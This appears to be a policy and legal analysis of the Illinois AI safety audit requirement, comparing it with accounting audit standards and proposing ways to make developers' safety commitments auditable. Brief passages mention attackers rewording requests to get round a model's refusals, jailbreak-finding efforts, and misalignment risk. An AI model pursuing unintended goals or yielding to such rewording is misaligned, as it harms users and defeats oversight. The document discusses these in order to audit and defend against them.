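Some states have made a broad duty of care more definite by listing specific documents. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of the frameworks named in the statute, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international standards. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version. With such a list, companies know which documents count and legislators don't have to write technical rules.

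Section 10(d) lists no documents, and the rest of the Act suggests that this was deliberate. The Act lists national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" separately when it describes what a developer's framework must cover, so legislators apparently did not equate best practices with published standards. They also knew how to give an outside document legal effect, as section 17 does for designated federal guidance. The Act gives no similar protection to an auditor who follows an ISO text.

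It is also unclear which document a judge would choose. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, not for their auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 is for certifiers, but it does not address evidence, so an auditor could follow it and still accept the logs. The IAASB's general assurance standard would have required the auditor to examine the developer's controls over its testing, but only for reasonable assurance, and the Illinois Act does not specify a level of assurance.

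A court or attorney general is therefore more likely to treat published documents as evidence of best practices than as the definition of them. The auditor's failure to read raw test results would be harder to excuse if several recognised texts recommended reading them than if none did.

### Choosing between the readings

The Act requires audits to be consistent with both what is "generally accepted" and what is "best", which can differ. A method is generally accepted if most of a profession uses or endorses it, but the best method may be one that few people have tried. In 2028, for example, reading a developer's logs might be generally accepted, while rerunning its tests might be better but not generally accepted.

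Courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and "best practices" would add little if it meant only the practices that auditors already accept. The drafting history also supports a separate meaning, because the later draft added "generally accepted auditing standards" without removing "best practices". But "generally accepted" could grammatically describe the best practices as well as the standards. A developer's lawyer would favour that reading because it would limit the clause to methods already in wide use.

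A judge seems most likely to interpret "best practices" as what a competent professional would do. Courts are used to applying that test, and it gives both halves of the clause a meaning. The accepted standards would set a minimum, and "best practices" would cover what a competent auditor adds when those standards don't address the peculiarities of AI. Common practice and published documents would be evidence of competence, but under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, the judge could reject a common practice that was plainly too lax. Because the Act requires work "consistent with" best practices, an auditor with a good reason could depart from the usual method.

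The Attorney General must first decide whether the question is worth raising. In the example, the developer broke its own framework by releasing a model without the promised safeguards. That is a separate violation, and the Attorney General can prove it without establishing how auditors should work. A claim about the quality of an audit makes more sense when the developer's own conduct is hard to judge or the audit was plainly a sham, such as when the auditor never opened the logs. Courts may therefore have few chances to interpret the clause, and the first cases may be too extreme to clarify the standard much.

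### Is the clause too vague to enforce?

A developer facing a penalty could argue that nobody could have known what the clause required. Due process under the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing people under a law that fails to give fair notice of what it prohibits. Two data security cases show how far that argument can go.

Hackers broke into the computer systems of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sued the company under a statute that bans unfair business practices in general terms. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never said which security measures the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected the argument. Civil laws that regulate business can be much less specific than criminal laws, and are too vague only if they amount to "no rule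 or standard at all". A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful, even if the law leaves some close calls.

The facts made this an easy case. The FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at critical points in its network, not just a weak one. In 2007 the agency had published a guidebook that advised against many of Wyndham's alleged practices, and it had filed public complaints against other companies over similar failings. The judges compared one of those complaints with the one against Wyndham, allegation by allegation, to show how closely they matched. Neither the guidebook nor the complaints were binding, but the judges thought both would have helped Wyndham see the risk.

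Illinois's Attorney General could use most of this reasoning, because the Act is a civil law that applies to large companies with good lawyers. But the developer in the first case would have a better argument than Wyndham did. The Illinois clause gives courts no test, whereas the federal statute has them weigh the likely harm to consumers against the benefits of the practice. The developer would also have no earlier Illinois complaints to consult. In a footnote, the *Wyndham* court acknowledged that civil laws with "quasi-criminal penalties" may face stricter review, and a developer would argue that penalties of up to $3 million qualify. It could add that the mistake was its auditor's, although the developer could have specified the auditor's methods in their contract.

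Official guidance would weaken these arguments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary that supports the law, suggests that the state agency responsible for the Act could publish a non-binding interpretation of what an adequate audit is. The Act does not expressly authorise this. But if the agency published guidance that recommended reading a sample of raw test results, a client whose auditor skipped that step could hardly claim to be surprised when the Attorney General objected.

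The FTC lost *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) because its order was too vague. A file with personal information about some 9,300 people had become available on a file-sharing network from a computer at LabMD, a medical laboratory. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A federal appeals court assumed that LabMD had broken the law but cancelled the order as unenforceable. The judges imagined a later hearing at which the FTC's expert testified that the programme lacked a necessary measure and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagreed. The order contained no standard for deciding which expert was right, so the FTC could never prove a violation by the "clear and convincing" evidence that such a hearing requires.

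A trial over the Illinois logs might well have the same two experts. But LabMD challenged an order addressed to one company. Such an order has to state what the company must do, while a statute can be more general. In an ordinary civil case, the judge or jury also only has to decide which side is more likely to be right, so they can reach a decision even when experts disagree. Soon after the ruling, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2018) and a co-author wrote in a blog post that the ruling was "quite narrow" and far from crippling for the FTC. The Illinois Attorney General would run into the same problem as the FTC if they asked a court to order a developer to obtain an audit "consistent with best practices" without further detail.

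The cancelled order contained a clause much like the Illinois one. It required LabMD to obtain an assessment every two years from an independent professional using "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession". The judges neither criticised nor approved that wording, because they cancelled the whole order for another reason. The FTC had made clear which profession it meant by listing acceptable credentials, such as Certified Information Systems Auditor, whereas the Illinois Act lists none.

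### The objection that no standards or auditors exist

Trade associations made a broader complaint while the bill was pending. On 26 May, the day before the House vote, NetChoice's vice president Amy Bos testified that the bill would make developers hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" (*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). She argued that nobody could comply because no standards body, regulator or industry group had developed auditing standards for frontier model safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) added in a letter to the governor that AI auditors had no recognised licensing or oversight (*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, 2026). The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) told the bill's sponsor that there were too few qualified auditors.

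Much of this is true, but Bos overstated the problem by claiming that the bill has no standards for what audits should assess. Section 10(d) directs the auditor to assess compliance with section 10, but the bill lacks detailed rules for how to do so. Bos also criticised a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, but neither is in the version that the Senate had passed five days earlier.

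Supporters replied that there was time to prepare. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the objection weak because audits do not begin until 2028, and predicted that the law would prompt people to develop expertise and methods. This is plausible, since firms have little reason to train staff for a service that nobody is required to buy. The center also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill, so at least two companies likely to need these auditors did not consider the task impossible. But Bos had already addressed the point about time, objecting that the bill provided no way for standards to develop, however long the wait. No Illinois official is assigned to write audit rules, so the delay will help only if someone else uses the time to develop standards.

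Supporters also argued that the audit is modest because it mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, not whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that backed the bill, described the auditor's task similarly in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

A limited scope makes the audit easier but doesn't remove the need for technical judgement. In the example, the auditor only had to check whether the developer had kept a simple promise about a 50% threshold, but still made a mistake by not recognising a faulty test. In a summary of the Act for clients, Cooley expects audits to involve complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. That goes somewhat beyond the text of section 10(d), but auditors will often have to examine such questions to check whether a developer's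 statements were true.

CCIA wanted Illinois to study the problem first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. Virginia told a state department to examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist, what technical standards are available, and whether the state could license independent verification organisations. A similar study could have produced the definitions that the Illinois clause lacks. It would have been less useful for predicting whether enough auditors would come forward, because that depends partly on whether the law creates work for them.

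The Act contains no exception for a developer that searches honestly in 2028 and finds no qualified auditor. But the Attorney General could choose not to sue, and the amount of any penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A developer that had hired the most capable auditor it could find, and kept a record of the search, would have a strong case for a small penalty or none.

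## What are generally accepted auditing standards, and do they fit AI?

The Illinois clause pairs "best practices" with an older technical term, generally accepted auditing standards. In the United States, these are the written rules that accountants follow when they audit an organisation's accounts. The profession wrote the first of them after an auditor missed a fraud while doing largely what other auditors did.

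### McKesson & Robbins and the first written standards

McKesson & Robbins was a large American drug company whose president, known as F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. The fraud came to light in December 1938. About $19 million of the $87 million in assets on the company's books did not exist, and much of this was inventory that the company claimed to hold in Canadian warehouses. The auditor, Price Waterhouse, had checked the paperwork for the inventory but had not inspected it or written to the supposed customers to confirm what they owed. Few auditors at the time considered either step compulsory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, concluded that the firm had followed accepted procedure in form but had not been vigilant enough.

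In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants, now the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), made both steps part of a normal audit. It did so in the first of a numbered series of statements on auditing procedure. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state in their reports whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", although nobody had yet written a list of them. The Institute published a draft in 1947, its members approved nine standards in 1948, and a tenth followed in 1949.

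American regulation therefore referred to these standards for six years before the profession drafted them. Illinois is in a similar position with best practices for AI audits, but accountants in 1941 had decades of shared practice and a professional body ready to write the rules.

The ten standards fitted on a page. Three covered the auditor's training, independence and care. The three fieldwork standards covered planning and supervising the audit, studying the client's internal controls, and gathering enough evidence. The last four covered the report, and most of them were written for an auditor comparing accounts with accounting principles. The first six would need little rewording for an audit of an AI developer.

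### Enron and a public overseer

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit, and Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. Auditors had worked under written standards for half a century by then, but the profession wrote those standards itself and enforced them mainly by having firms review each other.

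Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to public companies they audit, required lead partners to hand over each client's audit after five years, and had a committee of the client's board choose the auditor instead of its managers. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that writes standards for audits of public companies, inspects the firms and can punish them. The PCAOB began by adopting the AICPA's existing standards. Unlike the reforms after McKesson & Robbins, which changed what auditors do, the Act mainly changed who checks them and what else they may sell to a client.

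The Illinois Act includes rules on auditors' independence but has no equivalent of the PCAOB, although some researchers have proposed one for AI.

### What the inspectors find

In 2025 the PCAOB inspected parts of 780 public company audits by 143 firms. It found serious deficiencies in 23% of the audits, down from 38% a year earlier (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

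| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer public clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

These rates count what the PCAOB calls Part I.A findings, where inspectors believe the firm signed its report without enough suitable evidence for its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors also choose audits largely by risk (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*), so the rates don't describe audits in general.

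Auditors may not have improved as much as the sharp fall in 2025 suggests. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), calculates that the Big Four's earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. The post suggests that inspectors have become more lenient, because the SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) takes the figures as a sign of "meaningful progress" by the firms, but the Center is affiliated with the AICPA and so is not neutral.

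Whichever explanation is right, written standards don't guarantee good audits. The Big Four's fault rate was 12% in 2020 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). The rules changed too little in those years to explain the increase. Brokerage audits did far worse, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

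Readers of AI audits will not have figures like these. The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and brokerages, so it would not inspect an AI safety audit, even one performed by a Big Four firm.

### Rules for auditing other things

Auditors of American public companies now follow the PCAOB's standards, so "generally accepted auditing standards" strictly means the AICPA's rules for auditing the accounts of other organisations, such as private companies. These rules cover tasks such as attending a stocktake, but not how to check a safety test.

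The accounting profession has separate rules, which the AICPA calls attestation standards, for checking almost anything other than financial statements. A judge interpreting the Illinois clause might well look to them. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older version, lists "systems and processes" and compliance with laws among the subjects they can cover. Such work is now common. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 had an outsider check at least part of it.

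An accountant combines sections of these standards to suit the job. AT-C 105 applies to every engagement. The 200 series sets the level of service. An examination gives reasonable assurance, and a review gives limited assurance. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the accountant performs a list of checks and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. The 300 series adds rules for particular subjects. An accountant examining a developer's compliance with section 10 of the Illinois Act would probably use AT-C 105, AT-C 205 on examinations and AT-C 315 on compliance.

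That choice would settle two questions that the Act leaves open. The AICPA's current standards don't allow a review of compliance with laws, so an accountant who wanted to give a conclusion would have to give reasonable assurance. The developer would also first have to state in writing that it had complied. The AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) lets accountants measure a subject themselves without such a statement. MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, explains that companies may struggle to make formal statements about new or complex subjects. A direct examination would suit an auditor who wanted to test a model independently, but the standard does not apply to any subject covered by the 300 series, including compliance with laws.

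The main international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information is the IAASB's ISAE 3000. It is the foundation for the AICPA's sections on common concepts, examinations and reviews, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*, so the two sets of rules are similar. However, American states generally reserve reports under the AICPA's standards for licensed accounting firms, whereas ISAE 3000 is open to other professionals who follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. A specialist AI testing organisation could therefore use ISAE 3000 but would need an accounting firm to sign a report under the AICPA's standards.

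Neither body has a standard for AI safety. In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revising its general sections and adding two on sustainability. If adopted, the changes will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, almost a year and a half after the Illinois audit duty starts. The first Illinois auditors who use these standards will therefore mostly work from the existing text.

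### Accepting the job and checking the criteria

Suppose a developer states that its new model is "below our danger threshold for biological weapons". The developer defines this threshold in its framework as a score of 50% on a 200-question test that its own staff wrote.

The auditor first decides whether to take the job. The accounting firm RSM commented on the draft of a new AT-C 105 in the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). It proposed that auditors be free to accept or decline a legally required engagement when they expect not to get the evidence they need. Because Illinois requires the audit, this wording would let an auditor accept an engagement with a developer that planned to withhold its raw test results, but the auditor would have to address the missing evidence in the report.

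Next, the auditor confirms that the criteria are suitable. The international and American texts have similar tests for this but use different words.

| ISAE 3000 | AT-C 105 | Applied to the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | Readers want to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A quiz score is relevant only if it tracks that ability. |
| Completeness | Completeness | Written questions may leave out important kinds of help, such as guiding a novice through weeks of failed experiments. |
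| Reliability | Measurability | Two auditors will get similar scores only if the criteria fix the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the marking. |
| Neutrality | Objectivity | The developer's staff might have favoured questions that their models tend to get wrong, or set the threshold after seeing early scores. |
| Understandability | Not listed separately | A reader could take 50% to mean half as dangerous as an expert, so the criteria must explain what the figure means. |

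The developer's threshold looks precise, which mostly helps with reliability and does little for relevance. An auditor without expertise in biology could easily miss that weakness. ICAEW adds that criteria can suit one group of readers and not another. A government biologist might understand exactly what the 200 questions cover, while a customer reading the same report might think the model had passed a general safety test.

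### Risk and evidence

The auditor then works out where the developer's statement is most likely to be wrong and concentrates there. In an audit of accounts, this might be the sales recorded in the last days of the year, when managers are trying to meet a target. For the AI model, it might be a test that staff repeated several times in the week before a launch, or new marking software that nobody had checked against a human marker.

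The accounting approach to evidence transfers well to AI. An auditor needs enough relevant and reliable evidence. Evidence from an independent source is generally more reliable than the client's own account, and an original record is better than a summary. In the earlier example of the faulty logs, the auditor accepted the recorded score without reading any of the model's answers, much as Price Waterhouse accepted the paperwork without visiting the warehouses. An accountant who knew nothing about AI could have avoided that mistake by asking to see some of the answers.

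The rules on independence also need little adaptation. An auditor who helped design a developer's safety tests shouldn't judge whether those tests were sound, for the same reason that an accountant shouldn't audit books they kept. Independent auditors may be hard to find, since anyone with experience testing frontier models has probably worked for a developer or been paid by one.

The IAASB requires auditors to keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what they did, what they found and why they reached their conclusions. The rule makes just as much sense for AI, but Illinois developers may restrict how auditors take notes and copy material. An auditor would have to negotiate terms that allow adequate records, perhaps with the file stored on the developer's premises. Existing practice is also less thorough than the rule might suggest. RSM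 reported that lead auditors often document some of their judgements with only a yes-or-no sign-off, backed by a file review and discussions with their team.

### Materiality, sampling and measurement

Many auditors decide which errors in a company's accounts are material by starting with a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and then adjusting it for things like fraud that matter even when the sums are small. They also add up the errors they find, because several small ones may be material together.

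An auditor of the AI developer has no obvious equivalent of profit to start from. Correcting the model's score from 34% to 36% would probably change nobody's decision, but correcting it from 49% to 51% would mean the developer owed its users stronger safeguards. Other failures have no common unit, so an auditor could not add them up and compare the total with a limit. Suppose a developer finished one test late, left a filter off for an hour and gave a contractor too much access to the model's weights. The auditor would have to consider what harm each lapse made possible, and whether together they suggested that the developer's controls were not working.

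Sampling works for some parts of an AI audit. If 400 people lost their permission to use an internal model during the year, the auditor can pick 40 of them at random and check whether their access ended on time. Sampling works here because the list is complete and the cases are similar.

A model's behaviour is much harder to sample. Suppose an auditor sends the model 300 randomly chosen harmful requests and it refuses all of them. The auditor can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 1% of similar requests, but a 1% compliance rate would still mean 1,000 dangerous answers to 100,000 requests. The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the sample, and a determined attacker would keep changing the wording until something worked. Financial auditors also have to look for things people have deliberately hidden, but they have a finite set of transactions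 to search.

Accountants also have settled rules for measuring what they audit. Managers still have to use judgement, such as when they estimate how many customers will fail to pay, but accounting principles specify what the estimate should represent. No similar body of rules exists for measuring how much a model could help with a weapon. Two competent testers could get different scores because they gave the model different tools or amounts of time, without either making a mistake. Auditing standards can't solve this because they rely on suitable criteria already existing.

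### Reporting the result

An auditor who finds no material problem gives an unmodified conclusion. There are three alternatives. A qualified conclusion means that the developer complied except in a stated respect, an adverse one means that it did not comply, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to tell.

These forms match the Illinois Act fairly well. A finding that a developer "substantially complied" resembles the accountant's phrase "in all material respects", and a qualified conclusion suits a single serious deviation. A disclaimer fits less well, because the Act requires the auditor to describe whether the developer substantially complied. An auditor who had not seen enough evidence to tell would be honest to disclaim, but the Attorney General could then argue that the developer had failed to obtain the required audit. That risk gives the developer a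 good reason not to restrict the auditor's access too tightly.

### SOC 2 reports as a closer comparison

Accountants already audit technology companies' controls as well as their accounts. A business that stores customer records with a cloud provider can't inspect the provider's security itself, so it asks for a SOC 2 report, which presents the results of an accountant's examination of the provider's controls under the attestation standards. The AICPA's trust services criteria for these reports cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic both obtain SOC 2 reports for their commercial services.

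The criteria set general aims, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. One aim, for example, is to restrict access to protected information. A frontier developer might meet it by giving only 40 named engineers access to the model's weights and removing that access within a day when an engineer changes jobs. A type 1 report covers whether such controls are well designed on a particular date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year. The audit firm Linford & Co explains that the report also includes the company's own statement that the description of its services is accurate, so readers can see what the company claimed as well as what the auditor found.

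An audit of a frontier AI framework has a similar structure. The developer decides how to reduce a risk, describes its method, and lets an outsider check whether it followed that method. A type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and results, including failures, even when the overall opinion is favourable. An Illinois auditor could do the same, which would let readers judge whether a late test or a missing signature was serious. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already takes a similar approach.

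AI auditors who copied SOC 2 closely would inherit its weaknesses. A favourable report means that controls were suitable for the criteria and worked as described, not that they would keep out a skilled attacker. Companies normally share the reports only with customers and others with a reason to see them, whereas Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted version. Companies also choose which categories to include beyond security. One optional category, processing integrity, covers whether a system handles data completely and accurately. An auditor who applied it to a developer's testing software would ask how staff check that the software records whole answers. Asking this could have exposed the faulty logs, but a developer could leave the category out.

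## How can a vague safety commitment be turned into something auditors can check?

An Illinois auditor has to compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own promises, many of which are too vague to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's 2025 policy, in which the company wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic could not break that promise, because the word "may" also allows it not to seek any input.

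Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current framework for catastrophic risks, makes a firmer promise. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous it thinks its models are and what it is doing about the danger. Staff collect internal criticism of the draft, then send the draft to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, who decide whether to approve it. The policy adds: "We will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties with relevant expertise."

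Anthropic could break this promise, but nobody could say exactly when it had. An Illinois auditor might never have to assess it, because Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and covers legal requirements in separate documents. The sentence is still fairly typical of how developers write safety commitments.

### Converting the sentence

The auditor starts by restating the promise as a true-or-false claim about the past, such as "In 2027, Anthropic asked qualified outsiders to comment on most of its draft Risk Reports before the executives approved them." The original sentence doesn't mention approval, but the executives are supposed to receive any outside comments with the draft, so asking for comments after approval would be too late.

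Next, someone has to define the terms. The definitions below are illustrations and do not come from the policy.

| Anthropic's wording | Possible definition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "usually" | For more than half of the year's reports | Asking for one report out of two |
| "seek feedback" | Send the draft with a written request at least ten working days before approval | An email the night before |
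| "trusted" | Has signed a confidentiality agreement and passed a security check | Choosing only people who tend to agree |
| "external" | Has not worked for the company in the past two years and has no financial interest in it | A recent employee who still owns shares |
| "relevant expertise" | Has published or worked professionally on the risk in question | A cybersecurity expert commenting on pathogens |

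The developer should write these definitions before the year begins. Anthropic's policy makes the responsible officer responsible for interpreting it, and an officer who waited until December could define "usually" to fit the company's record. If each auditor wrote the definitions instead, two auditors might hold the same company to different rules. The auditor still has to check the developer's definitions against the accounting profession's tests for suitable criteria.

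The evidence would include the dated drafts, the requests, the replies, the approval records and the outsiders' professional histories. Anthropic should publish only two to four reports a year, so the auditor can check all of them instead of a sample:

1. List every Risk Report published during the year.
2. Compare the date of each request with the date of approval.
3. Ask the outsiders directly what they received and when.
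4. Check their independence and expertise against the definitions.
5. Check that the executives received any comments before deciding.

The last step is to decide what counts as an exception. A report is an exception if no suitable outsider received the draft in time. The company breaks its promise if half or more of the year's reports are exceptions. An outsider's refusal to comment is not an exception, because the company promised only to ask.

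Suppose a developer with this rule publishes three reports. It sends the first two to independent biologists and the third only to a former employee who owns shares. The developer has kept its promise, because two out of three is more than half. But if the third report was the first to cover a much more capable model, it was the one that most needed independent review. The auditor should therefore describe the exception even though the developer passed.

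The auditor also needs to know which version of the commitment applied on each day. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. An audit of that whole year would cover six versions.

### From one sentence to a whole framework

Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and how the developer carries it out are good enough to control the risks. An Illinois audit is mostly a compliance review, though it is required by law and they were writing about voluntary reviews.

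There are several ways to make a safety framework measurable. The cheapest is to grade each promise as written, but this leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation. Another is to translate the framework into controls, like those in a SOC 2 report, that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, a developer might want its safety case (its structured argument that a model is acceptably safe) to stay accurate after release. One proposal suggests five controls for this, including two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls.

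A reviewer can also grade how well developed a process is, on a scale from improvised to optimised. In the authors' five-level example for forecasting dangerous capabilities, a company at the lowest level makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, a common target, it makes forecasts consistently and uses them in decisions. The authors think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

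Controls suit an Illinois audit best because they produce specific findings, but they are expensive to design. A company could also hold every meeting on the list while its safety case went out of date, so a reviewer should read the safety case too.

The paper offers options, from undemanding to thorough, for other parts of a review. The Illinois law sets strict requirements for some of these parts and doesn't address others.

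| Question | Least demanding option | Most demanding option | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields | A competent auditor with experience of hiring safety experts |
| What evidence? | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also process records, interviews and technical evidence | "Reasonably necessary" materials |
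| How to assess? | Grade promises as written | A comprehensive set of controls | Not specified |
| What to publish? | That a review took place | A summary, with details for key outsiders | A summary and a redacted report |
| What follows a failure? | No delay to any work | Delay some work until key areas comply | No delay specified |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every year |

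The paper proposes such reviews but doesn't test them, so it can't show how well they work. It also warns that employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or have a financial stake in a release. Anthropic already promises a third-party review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### Steps, results and judgements

Most of the checks on the converted sentence test whether someone took a step, and auditors tend to agree about this because steps leave dated records. For example, Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Two auditors who count the names on the distribution list should get the same answer, but the count doesn't show whether anyone opened the file.

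A developer can instead promise a numerical result, such as a score below 50% on a dangerous-capability test. Auditors agree on results when the criteria specify the questions, settings and marking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of frontier developers, recommends rerunning tests whose results fall close to a threshold. It warns that small changes in prompts or settings can alter a score, and that a model's answers vary between runs even without such changes. A test with reproducible scores can still measure the wrong thing, as the earlier 200-question test might, so the Forum also describes reviews that check what a test measures.

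Some commitments sound numerical but depend on judgement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) that matches or beats all the outsiders the company pays to find them. Anthropic planned to assess this in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and declared the goal complete in October 2026. Two auditors could agree on how many jailbreaks each side found and still disagree about which set was more substantial.

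Other criteria explicitly require auditors to judge whether a company's reasoning was adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its case about misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, into eight claims. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Auditors are more likely to agree about such a claim if they all ask what evidence the company cites, whether it supports the claim, and whether the company dealt with the evidence against it. These questions expose unsupported conclusions, but a careful argument can still rest on a false assumption.

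A developer can also make a judgement easier to audit by naming who makes it. Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report on a highly capable model needs outside review if it is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if the responsible officer, the chief executive, the board or the company's oversight trust judges that it is. An auditor can easily check whether any of them made that judgement, but has no basis under the policy for overruling them.

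Criteria that require reasoned judgement are the hardest to apply consistently, but they come closest to testing whether a model is safe enough.

### Measuring agreement between auditors

A developer or standards body can test draft criteria by asking two auditors to apply them separately to the same evidence for, say, 50 commitments.

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
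| Auditor A passes | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Auditor A fails | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

The two auditors agree on 38 of the 50 commitments, so their observed agreement is 0.76. Some of that agreement could be chance, because each auditor passes 72% of the commitments and fails 28%. If they had decided at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 60% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.597).

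Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.76 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597), or about 0.40. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these auditors achieved about 40% of the possible improvement over chance. The developer's result on 12 of its 50 commitments would depend on which auditor it hired, and Illinois has the developer hire the auditor.

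The disagreements also show which commitments need better definitions. Suppose the developer rewrites the 12 disputed commitments. Both auditors then pass four of them, both fail another four, and they still disagree about the remaining four. Observed agreement rises to 0.92 and kappa to about 0.80.

Kappa can mislead when nearly everything passes, as it might in a compliance audit. If two auditors checked 50 commitments, both passed the same 44 and each failed a different three, they would agree 88% of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore also publish the table. Kappa also gives a dispute over a late web page the same weight as one over a bioweapons test, and it doesn't measure whether the auditors are right. In the earlier example of the faulty test logs, two auditors who read only the recorded score would have agreed on the wrong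 number.

### How published frameworks have scored

Researchers have graded developers' frameworks, though mostly without this kind of test. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators. It suggests applying them through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their grades after seeing other experts' answers. The paper includes only a sample grading to show how the rubric works.

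*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI second at 33% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the current one. A company that copied the best-scoring text on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the vagueness was avoidable.

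That best possible score was 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. The paper suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. This fits the difference between steps and results, since a company can promise that a committee will meet without having a way to measure risk.

One researcher first scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risk, and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. The team reported no kappa or other measure of agreement. Kappa can't be calculated from the final scores, because it requires people to grade separately before they confer. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so outsiders could regrade a sample. It also disclosed that its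 organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third.

Other graders have ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the website AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. Neither grader was necessarily careless, because AI Lab Watch also considered what companies do outside their frameworks.

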